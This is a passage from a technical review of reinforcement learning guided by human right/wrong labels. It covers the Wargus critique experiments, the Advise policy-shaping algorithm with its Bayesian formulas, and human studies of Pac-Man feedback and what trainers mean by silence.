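| Moves 0.3 from the bad action to unlabelled ones | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.69 | 2.30 |
| Moves 0.3 from the bad action to the good one | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

With δ at 0.5, the agent gets credit for abandoning the bad action even if it switches to one the trainer never labelled. It gets no credit for that switch if δ is 0, and the loss would be infinite in a state with only bad labels, whatever the agent did. But even with δ at 0.5, the model favours labelled actions over unlabelled ones that may be just as good, and the value 0.5 is a guess about what it means when a trainer leaves an action unlabelled.

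The error rates control how much each label counts. If both were 0.2, the expression would be 0.5 + 0.3π₊ − 0.3π₋. If both were 0.5, the labels would have no effect. The rates account only for labels that don't match the trainer's opinion. If the opinion is wrong, only the environment reward can correct it.

Recent theory supports the distinction between a few good answers and the full set. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies questions that have many correct answers, of which the learner sees one. It proves that the standard approach, choosing the model that makes the observed answers most likely, can fail to produce correct answers to new questions.

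*PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) shows that being told whether a proposed answer is right can be much more useful than seeing correct answers. In an example adapted from the paper, a learner chooses among three actions, and there are two possible cases. In the first, action 1 is acceptable in every state, along with one of the other two actions, which varies by state. In the second, actions 2 and 3 are acceptable in every state and action 1 never is. By asking once whether action 1 is right, the learner finds out which case it is in, and can then keep repeating action 1 in the first case or action 2 in the second. It could never find this out from a demonstrator who only shows actions 2 and 3. The paper is about single answers, not sequences of actions, but it suggests that labelling an agent's own moves can teach it things that demonstrations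 leave out.

### Trying eleven weights

The agent still needs a value for λ. Setting it to 0.5 would not give the two signals equal influence, because U is measured in game rewards and L in log probabilities. U is also an average, while L is a sum over critiqued states, so at any fixed λ the labels gain influence as they accumulate.

Rosenstein and Barto's *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture* (2002) describes an earlier system that uses a weight to blend the learner's action with a supervisor's. In the main experiment, the weight followed a schedule that increased the learner's share as it visited a state more often. The designers set the rate of increase, which did not depend on how good the supervisor was. The supervisor steered a simulated ship straight at its goal, which took 1,111 seconds against an optimal 537.

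Judah and colleagues found it hard to fix a schedule in advance, because the best λ varied widely between users, tasks and sets of labels. Their agent therefore tests values of λ in every practice stage. It first plays ten episodes, about a fifth of them with a more random version of its policy. It then finds the best θ for each of 11 values of λ, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, plays several episodes with each resulting policy, and keeps the one that earns the most environment reward. This lets the agent rely on a good trainer and ignore a bad one, but the trainer must wait while the agent runs these tests.

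Researchers now face the same choice when they train language models on both expert solutions and reward. *AMFT* (He, Feng and Li, 2025) combines the two losses with a weight μ and argues that a fixed or hand-made schedule is unlikely to be best. Their algorithm periodically estimates how a small change in μ would affect the reward on held-out problems and adjusts μ accordingly. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) describes a method closer to the 2010 critiques. The method adds a weighted bonus or penalty to the advantage of each critiqued step and leaves the task reward unchanged.

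A schedule can still work well if the supervision doesn't vary. Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot-control model on reward while penalising it for departing from a copy trained on 2,000 expert demonstrations. They held the penalty constant for 100,000 steps, then reduced it to zero over the next 200,000. After a million steps, the model succeeded on 77% of unfamiliar versions of its tasks. Training on reward alone had reached 64% by then and needed two million steps to reach 77%. This schedule only had to suit one set of demonstrations, whereas Judah and colleagues worked with people who differed in how much and how well they labelled.

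### Reusing four people's labels

Judah and colleagues tested their method on battles in Wargus, a real-time strategy game. The agent controls five soldiers against five controlled by the game's built-in AI. Every 20 game cycles, it chooses which of the ten units on the map each soldier should attack, including those on its own side. All five soldiers share one policy, which uses 27 hand-written features such as the health of the target. The agent earns reward for inflicting damage and killing enemies, and loses it for damage and deaths on its own side.

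The researchers first reused labels from their user study, described below. They chose the best and worst performers on each of two maps and gave the agent a quarter, half, three quarters or all of each person's labels, followed by up to 100 practice battles. The score is the winning side's remaining hit points, made negative if the agent loses. Each result is the score of the best policy found so far, averaged over five runs.

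| Map and source of labels | Number of labels | All labels, no practice | All labels, 100 battles | A quarter of the labels, 100 battles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1, none | 0 | −230.9 | −79.2 | – |
| Map 1, User 3 | 115 | −96.0 | 92.6 | −49.0 |
| Map 1, User 4 | 33 | 160.0 | 161.2 | −34.8 |
| Map 2, none | 0 | −210.9 | −33.7 | – |
| Map 2, User 1 | 36 | 21.0 | 87.6 | −5.7 |
| Map 2, User 2 | 91 | 64.0 | 118.8 | −83.0 |

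After 500 battles, reinforcement learning without labels scored only −7.4 on the first map and about 12 on the second. An agent given all the labels from any one user did far better after 100 battles. Practice mattered most for User 3, whose labels alone produced a losing policy. User 4 gave the fewest labels but got the best result, which practice barely improved, so the number of labels does not reliably indicate how useful they are.

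More labels usually helped, but Judah and colleagues mention one exception, in which User 3's third quarter of labels made the agent worse until it had practised for more than ten battles. The table shows another exception, where the agent scored −83.0 after 100 battles with a quarter of User 2's labels, compared with −33.7 with no labels. Testing the weights evidently does not guarantee that bad or unrepresentative labels are harmless, even though λ = 1 was always an option. The tests are short and battles vary, so the agent can pick the wrong weight.

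### Ten people and two systems

In the user study, ten people unfamiliar with the system each trained two agents on different maps. They had 30 minutes to train one agent from labels alone and 60 minutes to train the other from labels and practice. The extra time allowed for practice stages of three to seven minutes. The table shows how many people reached each score.

| Score reached | Labels alone | Labels and practice |
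|---|---|---|
| −50 | 10 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 | 9 |
| 50 | 9 | 6 |
| 80 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 2 | 2 |

Most people did much better with either system than reinforcement learning had done alone in 500 battles. But they had slightly more success when the agent did not also practice. The gap is largest at a score of 50, where the published total for the combined system is 6 out of 10. That total seems to be wrong, because the paper's separate counts for the two maps, 2 out of 4 and 6 out of 6, add up to 8. The text also reports that everyone on the second map reached 50 with either system. If 8 is correct, the two systems differed by one person at 50 and two at 80, which could easily be chance in a group of ten. It is still surprising that an agent with twice the time and an extra source of information did no better.

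Judah and colleagues suggest several reasons, based on questionnaires and on watching the sessions. People training the agent on labels alone saw the effect of their critiques almost immediately, and most gave it nearly twice as many labels. With the combined system they had to wait for practice to finish, and sometimes the resulting policy was poor and appeared not to reflect their critiques. This frustrated them, which probably made their later labels worse.

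The researchers also think the practice stages were too short to make up for the missing labels, and their reused-label experiment supports this. With all of a person's labels, the first ten practice battles raised User 3's score by 3 points and did not improve the other three users' scores; the large gains came later. The researchers propose letting people leave during practice and check in occasionally, as they could in ordinary use.

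More practice would not remove every cause of the frustration. The agent chooses λ by environment reward alone, so if a policy that ignores the labels scores best in the tests, the agent adopts it. Some of the researchers later reversed this priority in *Imitation Learning with Demonstrations and Shaping Rewards* (Judah, Fern and colleagues, 2014), which describes the 2010 system as maximising reward even if it has to ignore the teacher. The new system maximises a rule-of-thumb reward only among policies that fit the teacher's demonstrations almost as well as possible, and it searches for a weight that meets this condition. That suits tasks where the teacher's behaviour defines success, such as driving in a particular person's style. In Wargus the aim is to win the battle, so the agent should eventually overrule a teacher who is wrong about tactics.

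## Advise, which treats feedback as Bayesian evidence about the best action

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) calculates how much weight to give a trainer's labels, which the Wargus agent had to find out by playing test battles. Its algorithm, Advise, uses one number about the trainer, the consistency C, to turn a record of "right" and "wrong" labels into a probability that each action is the best one. The agent then multiplies these probabilities by those it has inferred from environment reward. Bahrpeyma considers the main theoretical contribution of this line of work to be recognizing that human feedback is not a reward. Researchers still use the formulas, for example in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

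### From labels to a probability

Suppose a trainer has called a move "right" u times and "wrong" v times. If the move is optimal, each "right" had probability C and each "wrong" had probability 1 − C, so the probability of this record is proportional to C^u (1 − C)^v. If the move is not optimal, every "right" was a mistake, and the probability is proportional to C^v (1 − C)^u. Bayes' rule multiplies each figure by how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. Advise starts with both equally plausible, so these priors cancel:

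P(optimal) = C^u (1 − C)^v / [C^u (1 − C)^v + C^v (1 − C)^u] = C^Δ / [C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ]

Here Δ = u − v is the label balance, the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones. Only this difference matters, so two "right" labels count as much as eight "right" and six "wrong" labels.

The odds that the move is optimal are (C/(1 − C))^Δ to 1, so each "right" label multiplies them by C/(1 − C) and each "wrong" label divides them by it. At a consistency of 0.8, this factor is 4. One "right" label then gives a probability of 0.8, and a second raises it to 16/17, or 0.94. At a consistency of 0.55, the factor is only 1.22, and reaching similar odds takes 14 more "right" labels than "wrong" ones. Because this trainer is wrong almost half the time, building that lead takes about 140 labels on average, compared with three or four from the better trainer. At 0.5, the factor is 1 and labels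 have no effect. Below 0.5, it is less than 1, so the agent learns to do the opposite of what the trainer recommends.

### One best action in each state

This version judges every action separately, and any number of them may be optimal. Griffith and colleagues preferred a stronger assumption, that the trainer has exactly one best action in mind in each state. There is then only one hypothesis for each action, instead of one for every possible set of optimal actions. If action a is the best one, its own labels contribute C^Δ(a), and the labels on every other action j contribute (1 − C)^Δ(j). The feedback policy, the set of action probabilities inferred from labels alone, is therefore

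π_F(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ(j) over the other actions)

These are relative weights, so the agent has to divide each by their total. Dividing them all by (1 − C) raised to the sum of every Δ in the state, which is the same number for each action, leaves a much simpler rule:

π_F(a) ∝ (C/(1 − C))^Δ(a)

Each action's weight now depends only on its own labels, but the weights are normalized to sum to 1, so praise for one action lowers the probability of all the others.

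In the reviews NeurIPS published with the paper, two of the three reviewers questioned this assumption. One thought it a bit too strong and asked what would happen if a trainer wavered between two good actions. Griffith and colleagues replied that Advise could also use a weaker assumption. They chose the stronger one because it lets Advise learn more from each label, and because they expected people to favour one action far more often even when several were optimal. They added that if a trainer praised several actions, all of them would still become more likely than the bad ones, but more slowly.

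The formula supports this last point. If the trainer has praised two actions twice each and left a third unlabelled, the weights at C = 0.8 are 16, 16 and 1, so each praised action gets a probability of about 48%. But the reply does not cover a trainer who knows only one of the good actions and labels the other wrong. Advise would then treat that label as evidence against a good action and learn to avoid it.

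### Inferring probabilities from reward

To combine labels with reward, the agent also needs a reward policy, π_R, which gives the probability that each action is best according to environment reward alone. An ordinary Q-learning table stores only one estimate per action, without recording how reliable it is. Griffith and colleagues therefore used a method from *Bayesian Q-learning* (Dearden, Friedman and Russell, 1998).

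In this method, the agent keeps a probability distribution over each Q-value. It assumes that the return from an action follows a normal distribution with an unknown mean, which is the Q-value, and an unknown spread. Four numbers describe the agent's beliefs about the mean and spread, and the agent updates them with a short calculation after each new experience.

The agent can then choose each action with the probability that its Q-value is the highest. It can do this without calculating the probability, by drawing one random value from its belief about each action's Q-value and taking the action with the highest draw. To find π_R, Advise repeats this process many times and counts how often each action has the highest draw.

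For example, suppose an agent at square A of the six-square game estimates a Q-value of 0.5 for moving to B and 0.2 for stepping into the pit, with standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. If both beliefs are roughly normal, the difference between the Q-values has a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so moving to B is better with a probability of 73%. If more experience shrinks the standard deviations to 0.12 and 0.16 without changing the estimates, the probability rises to 93%. Boltzmann selection at a temperature of 1 would give moving to B a probability of 57% in both cases, because it ignores uncertainty.

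The weak point is the update, because after a move the agent has seen only one reward and must estimate the rest of the return from its beliefs about the next state. The simpler of the two updates that Dearden and colleagues proposed treats this estimate almost as if it were an observation, so the agent soon becomes too confident and may settle on a poor policy. The other update is more cautious but requires numerical integration.

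Choosing actions by their probability of being best also did badly in one of the 1998 tests, a maze with 264 states where the agent collected flags. In the second 20,000 steps, it earned an average of 176 points with the simple update and 122 with the cautious one, while Boltzmann selection earned 1,024. One reason may be that the method ignores how much better one action might be than another.

Griffith and colleagues knew their learner explored too little, so they added a parameter and tuned it by hand until the learner did nearly as well as possible, using 0.5 for one of their two games and 0.0001 for the other. This complicates their claim that Advise has a single parameter independent of the task. Advise itself adds only one parameter, but the hand-tuned one affects how confident π_R is, and therefore how easily labels can override it.

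### Multiplying the two policies

Advise combines the two sets of probabilities by multiplying them and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

π(a) ∝ π_R(a) × π_F(a)

For this step Griffith and colleagues cite Bailer-Jones and Smith (2011), in *Combining probabilities*, a technical note on classifying stars and quasars. Translated into the terms used here, its rule is

P(a is best | rewards and labels) ∝ P(a is best | rewards) × P(a is best | labels) / P(a is best)

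The last term is the prior, the probability before any evidence. Both of the other terms already include it, so multiplying them counts it twice, and dividing by it removes the extra copy. If the prior is uniform, it is the same for every action and can be left out, as it is in Advise. Leaving it out gives the wrong probabilities if the designer has given the agent starting Q-values that favour some action. Suppose the prior probability of being the best action is 0.6 for one action and 0.2 for each of two others. If both policies start from this prior, then with no evidence their product gives the favoured action a probability of 0.36/0.44, or 82%, rather than 60%.

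The rule also requires conditional independence, meaning that once the best action is known, the agent's rewards give no further information about the trainer's labels. This is plausible if the trainer judges moves from knowledge of the game, but less so if the trainer says "wrong" whenever the score drops, because those labels repeat what the agent has already learned from the reward.

From square B of the six-square game, the agent can move back to A, on to C, or down into the pit. Suppose its limited experience gives these moves probabilities π_R of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The trainer, with a consistency of 0.8, has said "wrong" once about going back and "right" twice about moving to C, and has never commented on the pit. The weights from the labels are 4^(−1) = 0.25, 4² = 16 and 4⁰ = 1. Multiplying them by π_R gives 0.125, 4.8 and 0.2, which add up to 5.125.

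| Move from B | Label balance | π_R | π_F | Advise | Independent version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back to A | −1 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| On to C | +2 | 0.30 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Into the pit | 0 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Three labels are enough to reverse the agent's preference and make it choose the correct move 94% of the time.

The last column uses the version in which several actions may be optimal. It multiplies π_R by 0.2, 0.94 and 0.5, the separate probabilities that each move is good. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) used this version with people. Criticism can push an action's probability as close to zero as the labels justify. But an unlabelled action already has a probability of 0.5, and praise can raise this to at most 1, so praise can at most double an action's weight. The agent therefore still steps into the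 pit 21% of the time. To steer it away, the trainer would have to label the pit move itself, whereas praise for C was enough under the stronger assumption that only one action is optimal.

A NeurIPS reviewer objected that multiplying the two distributions gives both sources equal weight even if one is less reliable, and suggested using C to correct this. Griffith and colleagues answered that C already does so. If C is close to 0.5, π_F is nearly flat, so multiplying by it changes little. Similarly, an agent with little experience has a nearly flat π_R and mostly follows the labels. The reply is correct as long as both distributions are well calibrated, but Griffith and colleagues had to tune the confidence of π_R by hand.

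### How close Advise is to action biasing

Cederborg and colleagues used ordinary Q-learning with Boltzmann selection instead of Bayesian Q-learning. In that setting π_R(a) is proportional to e^(Q(a)/τ), where τ is the temperature. Combining it with the one-best-action version of π_F gives

π(a) ∝ e^(Q(a)/τ) × (C/(1 − C))^Δ(a) = e^([Q(a) + wΔ(a)]/τ), where w = τ ln(C/(1 − C))

Advise is a form of action biasing, which adds a weighted measure of human approval to the Q-values when the agent chooses an action. Advise uses the label balance instead of predicted approval, and the consistency determines the weight. At a temperature of 1, each label is equivalent to 1.39 units of return if the consistency is 0.8 and 0.20 units if it is 0.55.

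The reviewer who objected to equal weighting also argued that counting labels converts them into values, which Griffith and colleagues claimed to avoid. That objection looks stronger in light of the formula. Griffith and colleagues replied that Δ is used only to estimate how likely an action is to be right. It does not measure future reward and is never used to update the Q-values. That distinguishes Advise from reward shaping, but not from action biasing, which also leaves the updates alone. They conceded to another reviewer that Advise is most similar in principle to methods like action biasing, and said its main innovation was the probabilistic interpretation. In practice, this interpretation means that a designer has to estimate how often the trainer is right, which has a definite answer, instead of guessing how many points of reward a "right" label is worth.

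The two methods still differ in how the influence of feedback changes over time. Knox and Stone's model predicts the typical strength of the trainer's approval, so repeating the same judgement doesn't make the prediction grow indefinitely, and the prediction's weight shrinks on a schedule. In Advise, the label balance grows with every repetition, and old labels are never discounted. With Boltzmann selection at a fixed temperature, a mistaken label can therefore make the agent's behaviour permanently worse. Suppose the agent at square A knows the true Q-values, 0.81 for moving to B and 0 for the pit, and the trainer has once mistakenly called the pit "right". At a temperature of 1 and a consistency of 0.8, the weights are e^0.81 = 2.25 for B and 4 for the pit, so the agent steps into the pit 64% of the time, however much more experience it gets.

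Bayesian Q-learning avoids this problem because the trainer's influence fades as the agent's own evidence grows. As the agent gathers evidence that the pit is bad, the pit's probability in π_R falls towards zero, eventually far enough to outweigh a fixed number of labels.

### Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated trainer

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger. In Pac-Man, the agent had to eat two food pellets on a 5×5 grid while avoiding a ghost. In Frogger, it had to cross a 4×4 grid with two moving cars and two water hazards. The rewards in both games were +500 for winning, −500 for losing, and −1 for each time step. In Pac-Man, the agent also received +10 for each pellet.

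The trainer was an oracle, a program that labels actions by comparing them with a known good policy. A person first marked the optimal action in every state. The experimenters then set the feedback likelihood L, which is the probability that the oracle responded to an action, and the consistency C of its feedback. Where several actions were optimal, they subtracted 10 points from the environment reward for all but one, so that only one remained optimal. The experiments therefore did not test how Advise performs when its assumption of a single best action is false.

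The experiments compared Advise with action biasing, control sharing (in which the agent sometimes takes the trainer's preferred action instead of choosing its own) and reward shaping. All four were added to Bayesian Q-learning, and each was tested in 500 runs of 300 episodes. The scores in the table are each method's total reward minus that of Bayesian Q-learning without a trainer, divided by the maximum possible reward. A negative score means the method earned less than it would have without a trainer. Each cell gives the score for Pac-Man first and Frogger second.

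| Method | Ideal (L = 1, C = 1) | "Reduced consistency" | "Reduced frequency" | Moderate (L = 0.5, C = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 / 0.45 | −0.01 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 / 0.16 | −0.33 / 0.05 | 0.16 / 0.04 | 0.25 / 0.09 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 / 0.07 | −2.87 / −0.32 | 0.01 / 0.02 | −0.18 / 0.01 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 / 0.11 | −0.47 / 0.00 | 0.14 / 0.03 | 0.17 / 0.05 |

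Advise was clearly the best method in both games when every action received a correct label. But such complete feedback effectively tells the agent the right action in each state it visits. One reviewer pointed out that an agent could use the same information as demonstrations and start from a very good policy. The authors replied that people may find it easier to criticise moves as they happen than to give a complete, optimal demonstration, and that they also wanted to study sparse feedback.

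Results were mixed in the moderate case, which is closer to what a person might provide. Advise did best in Frogger, but in Pac-Man it scored 0.13 while action biasing scored 0.25. Griffith and colleagues attribute action biasing's higher score in Pac-Man partly to its giving labels too much influence. With labels arriving after half of all actions, that influence pushed the agent towards the goal without trapping it in loops.

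Reward shaping did produce loops, as one would expect from Ng and colleagues' theorem. In Frogger, the agent could circle forever if each label was worth more than 1 point, so the experimenters had to limit a label's value to 1, compared with 100 in Pac-Man. The Pac-Man agent also moved back and forth between neighbouring squares, but only until the ghost came close enough to chase it away. The Advise paper calls its reward-shaping results misleading for this reason.

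### A table that contradicts itself

The two middle column headings are in quotation marks because the published table contradicts the paper's text. In the text, reduced consistency means a label after every action with C = 0.55, and reduced frequency means correct labels after only a tenth of actions. The table swaps these settings, giving L = 0.1 and C = 1 for "reduced consistency" and L = 1 and C = 0.55 for "reduced frequency". Griffith and colleagues' conference proceedings text and their shorter version both contain the same contradiction, so comparing the copies doesn't show which is correct.

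One reviewer said that the submitted table listed the conditions in a different order from the figures, and called its second column "Reduced Feedback". The headings in the published table follow the order of the figures, so the authors probably rearranged the columns and forgot to move the values of L and C. They may instead have moved only the headings, in which case the results belong with the printed values of L and C.

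Most of the evidence favours the headings. According to the text, the rival methods blocked learning in several cases of reduced consistency, and the third column of results is the most extreme example. That column contains control sharing's −2.87 when the two games are counted separately. In a separate test of action biasing on Pac-Man with C = 0.55, the agent did best when it ignored the labels, which fits the −0.33 better than the 0.16.

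The amount of information in the labels also suggests that Advise should benefit more from rare correct labels than from frequent unreliable ones. If an action is equally likely to be right or wrong, a perfectly reliable label provides one bit of information and a label with a consistency of 0.55 provides about 0.007 bits. Correct labels on a tenth of actions therefore carry about 14 times as much information as labels on every action at 0.55. Advise's scores of 0.21 and 0.16 make sense for the rare correct labels, while scores of −0.01 and 0.02 make sense for the frequent labels, which are nearly noise.

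Whichever reading is right, Advise never did noticeably worse than learning without a trainer in the two degraded conditions, while each of the other methods did much worse in at least one Pac-Man condition. If the headings are correct, frequent, unreliable labels caused the other methods' poor results.

But the comparison favoured Advise. The experimenters tuned the other methods in the ideal case and kept those settings throughout, although they acknowledged that different settings might work better with poorer feedback. They knew the feedback's consistency, C, in every condition but supplied it only to Advise, arguing that knowing it would not have helped them set the other methods' parameters. But for action biasing with Boltzmann selection, the weight can be calculated from C as w = τ ln(C/(1 − C)). When they tested larger biases on Pac-Man, a value of 1,000 per label beat learning alone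 at C = 0.8 but did far worse than learning alone at C = 0.55. Action biasing with a weight based on C might have avoided much of that harm, so the experiment shows the value of knowing the trainer's reliability more clearly than the value of Advise's particular formula.

### A larger game and a wrong estimate of consistency

Griffith and colleagues also tested the methods on a six-by-six Frogger grid with four cars. To build the oracle, they ran Bayesian Q-learning 500 times for 50,000 episodes and took the highest-valued action in each of the 33,360 states identified. Feedback was moderate, with L = 0.5 and C = 0.8. Averaged over 160 runs of 50,000 episodes, Advise still learned faster than Bayesian Q-learning alone, while the other three methods made almost no difference.

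The other methods failed because their designers had set the labels' influence to fade at a rate that suited the smaller game. An agent takes much longer to learn the larger game, so the labels lost their influence before the agent could make full use of them. Griffith and colleagues say that slower fading would have restored the benefit, but someone would have had to find the new settings by hand. Advise needed no adjustment, because a trainer who is right 80% of the time on a small grid is assumed to be just as accurate on a large one. The oracle was designed to be, but a person may well make more mistakes as a game becomes more complicated.

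In practice nobody knows the true consistency, so the researchers also tested Advise with incorrect estimates. The oracle commented on half of all actions, with a true consistency of 0.8. With an estimate of 0.55, the agent learned hardly any faster than it did without feedback. This follows from the formula, because that estimate gives each label only a seventh of its proper influence on the log-odds. With an estimate of 1.0, the agent learned faster than it did with the correct value.

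The second result is odd for a method described as Bayes-optimal. If both policies were accurate and the agent combined them optimally, a false belief about the trainer should not help. One possible explanation is that π_R was too confident, and giving the labels too much weight compensated for this. Another is that Advise chooses each action with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best. An agent that is 94% sure of a move still picks another 6% of the time, and a higher estimate of C makes it settle on one action sooner.

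Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating C can produce a poor policy, especially if labels are rare. They still recommend the closest overestimate of the true value in the full paper, using wording that a reviewer suggested. The shorter version recommends staying as close to the true value as possible, which is safer advice for human trainers.

### Mistakes that repeat

Advise assumes that the trainer knows the right answer and makes errors only in communicating it, such as by pressing the wrong button. These errors are independent, so they tend to cancel out. The oracle made the same kind of error, since whether it answered correctly each time did not depend on its other answers. Griffith and colleagues argue that, under this assumption, enough feedback will identify the optimal policy with certainty unless C is exactly 0.5.

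A trainer who misunderstands the game makes the same mistake every time. Suppose they believe a bad move is good and call it "right" ten times. At a consistency of 0.8, Advise multiplies the odds in favour of the move by 4^10, or about a million. This would be correct if the ten mistakes were independent, since they would then occur together only about once in ten million times. But they all came from one misunderstanding, so the other nine labels added no evidence to the first, which alone would have multiplied the odds by 4.

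Bailer-Jones and Smith explain this kind of dependence with two students who take different exams on the same morning. Both are rugby fans, and there was a late match the night before, so their results are linked even though they look unrelated. A bad mark for one student makes it more likely that both stayed up late, and therefore that the other also did badly. The trainer's misunderstanding links the ten labels in the same way.

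Cederborg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a teacher who misjudges an action once may be more likely to misjudge it again. In 2020, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz made a similar observation about feedback from machines, where a vision system that cannot detect objects beyond a certain range will be unreliable about the same actions every time. An average consistency of 0.8 doesn't distinguish a trainer who is wrong a fifth of the time on every action from one who is always wrong on a fifth of the actions.

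Repeated labels provide only limited evidence if the trainer may have misunderstood an action. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the trainer will always mislabel a particular action. Starting from even odds, no number of identical labels can justify odds above 19 to 1 that the label is correct. Advise has no such limit, and overestimating C makes the problem worse. With C estimated at 0.95, ten identical labels multiply the odds by about six trillion.

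Mistaken praise is easier to recover from than mistaken criticism. An agent that follows mistaken praise keeps trying the action, so it keeps learning from the environment that the action is bad, though the trainer may be adding new praise each time. An agent that believes mistaken criticism almost never tries the action, so it gathers almost no evidence that could correct the mistake. The version that allows several good actions limits the effect of praise but does not reduce this danger. With C set to 0.7, the value Cederborg and colleagues used, ten mistaken "wrong" labels leave an action with about 1/2,400 of the weight of an unlabelled one.

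Advise estimates π_R by sampling, which adds a practical difficulty. If the agent draws 1,000 samples and an action is best in none of them, its estimated probability is exactly zero, and no amount of praise can raise it. If the action is best in just one, ten "right" labels are enough to make the agent choose it about 99.9% of the time. Small sampling errors can therefore determine whether the agent ignores or follows a trainer's repeated mistake.

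Skilled trainers can cause similar trouble on purpose. A NeurIPS reviewer described teaching a rat to pull a chain by rewarding it first for approaching the chain, then only for touching it, and finally only for pulling it. Griffith and colleagues replied that such labels would guide the agent's exploration, and that the agent would rely on what it had learned from environment reward once the trainer stopped. But the early praise stays in the label balance, so the agent's own evidence has to outweigh it, or the trainer has to cancel it with an equal number of "wrong" labels. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) found that people do change what they praise as a learner improves, and the label balance cannot record that an earlier judgement no longer applies.

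## What happens when real people give the feedback

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise only with simulated trainers, called oracles. In 2015, Cederborg and colleagues tried it with 26 volunteers. The volunteers' labels were better than an oracle's, although the researchers had expected them to be useful but not as good.

### Twenty-six people and an oracle

The volunteers first played Pac-Man for five minutes and practised judging moves on one recording. Each then judged two more five-minute recordings, made on different boards. The experimenters had played these games, winning some and losing others. Pac-Man paused after every move so that the volunteer could press "c" for a correct action, "b" for a bad one, or nothing. Everyone judged the same moves, so nobody had an advantage from seeing a better or worse player.

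The oracle labelled the moves in the same recordings. The researchers built it by training a Q-learning agent until the agent always won. The oracle labelled a move "right" if this agent would have made it and "wrong" if not, and gave no label in situations that had not come up in the agent's training.

For each set of labels, new Q-learning agents played 1,000 games, with the labels influencing their moves from the start. They used the version of Advise that allows several good actions in a state, with the consistency C set to 0.7. Q-learning eventually finds an optimal policy on these boards anyway, so the researchers measured performance during learning, as the average reward per game over the 1,000 games. The rewards matched those in Griffith and colleagues' version of Pac-Man.

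| Source of labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Oracle | 444 | 372 |
| People, open-ended instructions | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means approval | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means disapproval | 459 | 410 |

With the open-ended instructions, people's labels improved the score twice as much as the oracle's on board 2 and three times as much on board 3. The published margins of error are too narrow because they were calculated as if the 30 learning runs from each person's labels were independent. Counting each person once widens the margins to about ±6 points on board 2 and ±23 on board 3, which are still smaller than people's leads over the oracle of 18 and 41 points.

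The oracle's feedback worked less well than people's because it favored only one way to win. Cederborg and colleagues examined its labels and found that it had marked down moves from other winning routes, whereas people could approve of several routes.

Suppose Pac-Man has four possible moves with equal Q-values, and the recording shows one that starts a good route. Without labels, the agent makes that move 25% of the time. One "right" label raises this to 32%, and one "wrong" label lowers it to 17%. The oracle's "wrong" label doesn't identify the move it would have preferred, so the lost probability is spread over the other three moves, including any that lead towards the ghost. The oracle's labels still helped overall, because the oracle was correct in dangerous situations where only one move would let Pac-Man escape.

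If a game has several good policies, an oracle that judges actions by only one of them will give some wrong labels, even though it always agrees with its own policy and so has a consistency of 1. Griffith and colleagues avoided this problem by adjusting the rewards so that only the oracle's answer was correct. Their results with a perfect oracle are therefore not an upper limit on what people could achieve in an ordinary game.

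### What people mean by saying nothing

The volunteers gave no label about 30% of the time, and Advise normally ignores silence. To find out whether it should do so, Cederborg and colleagues told the volunteers after the first judgements that the study was really about silence, and divided them into two groups of 13. They told one group that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other that Pac-Man would take it to mean it could have done better. Both groups then judged the same two recordings again, mirrored left to right so that they looked new.

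Telling people that silence meant approval lowered the score by 15 points on board 2 and 42 on board 3, which removed nearly all of their advantage over the oracle. Telling them that it meant disapproval made almost no difference. Tiredness or practice can't explain the gap between the groups, because both did everything in the same order. More likely, the gap arose because the first group was told to press "c" only when sure that a move was the best one, so many ordinary good moves would have gone without praise.

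The researchers also kept the labels from the open-ended instructions and changed only how the agent interpreted silence. Treating silence as "right" improved learning, significantly so on board 3. This interpretation worked best even with labels from people told that silence meant disapproval.

Another test by Cederborg and colleagues weakens the explanation that people naturally use silence to approve. An agent given a "right" label for every recorded move did significantly better than one given a "wrong" label for every recorded move. A player who moves at random almost always dies, and the experimenters had won some of the recorded games, so a recorded move was usually a better choice than an untried one. Treating silence as approval therefore partly taught the agent to copy the experimenters. If people were judging a beginner that moved almost at random, the same rule would label many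 bad moves as right.

### Inferring a trainer's strategy

A dog trainer's silence means "wrong" if the trainer only gives treats for good behaviour, and "right" if the trainer only scolds. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2014) builds this difference into an algorithm called SABL, for strategy-aware Bayesian learning. The journal version, *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015), adds larger studies of how people train.

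SABL assumes that the trainer has one correct action in mind for each situation and recognises whether the agent took it with probability C. The trainer then decides whether to respond. The probability of silence is μ₊ after an action the trainer thinks is correct, and μ₋ after one the trainer thinks is incorrect. This gives each response a likelihood:

| Response | If the action is correct | If the action is incorrect |
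|---|---|---|
| "Right" | C(1 − μ₊) | (1 − C)(1 − μ₊) |
| "Wrong" | (1 − C)(1 − μ₋) | C(1 − μ₋) |
| Silence | Cμ₊ + (1 − C)μ₋ | (1 − C)μ₊ + Cμ₋ |

Dividing the middle column by the last one shows how much a response changes the odds that the action is correct. The μ terms cancel for the two labels, so each label counts exactly as it does in Advise.

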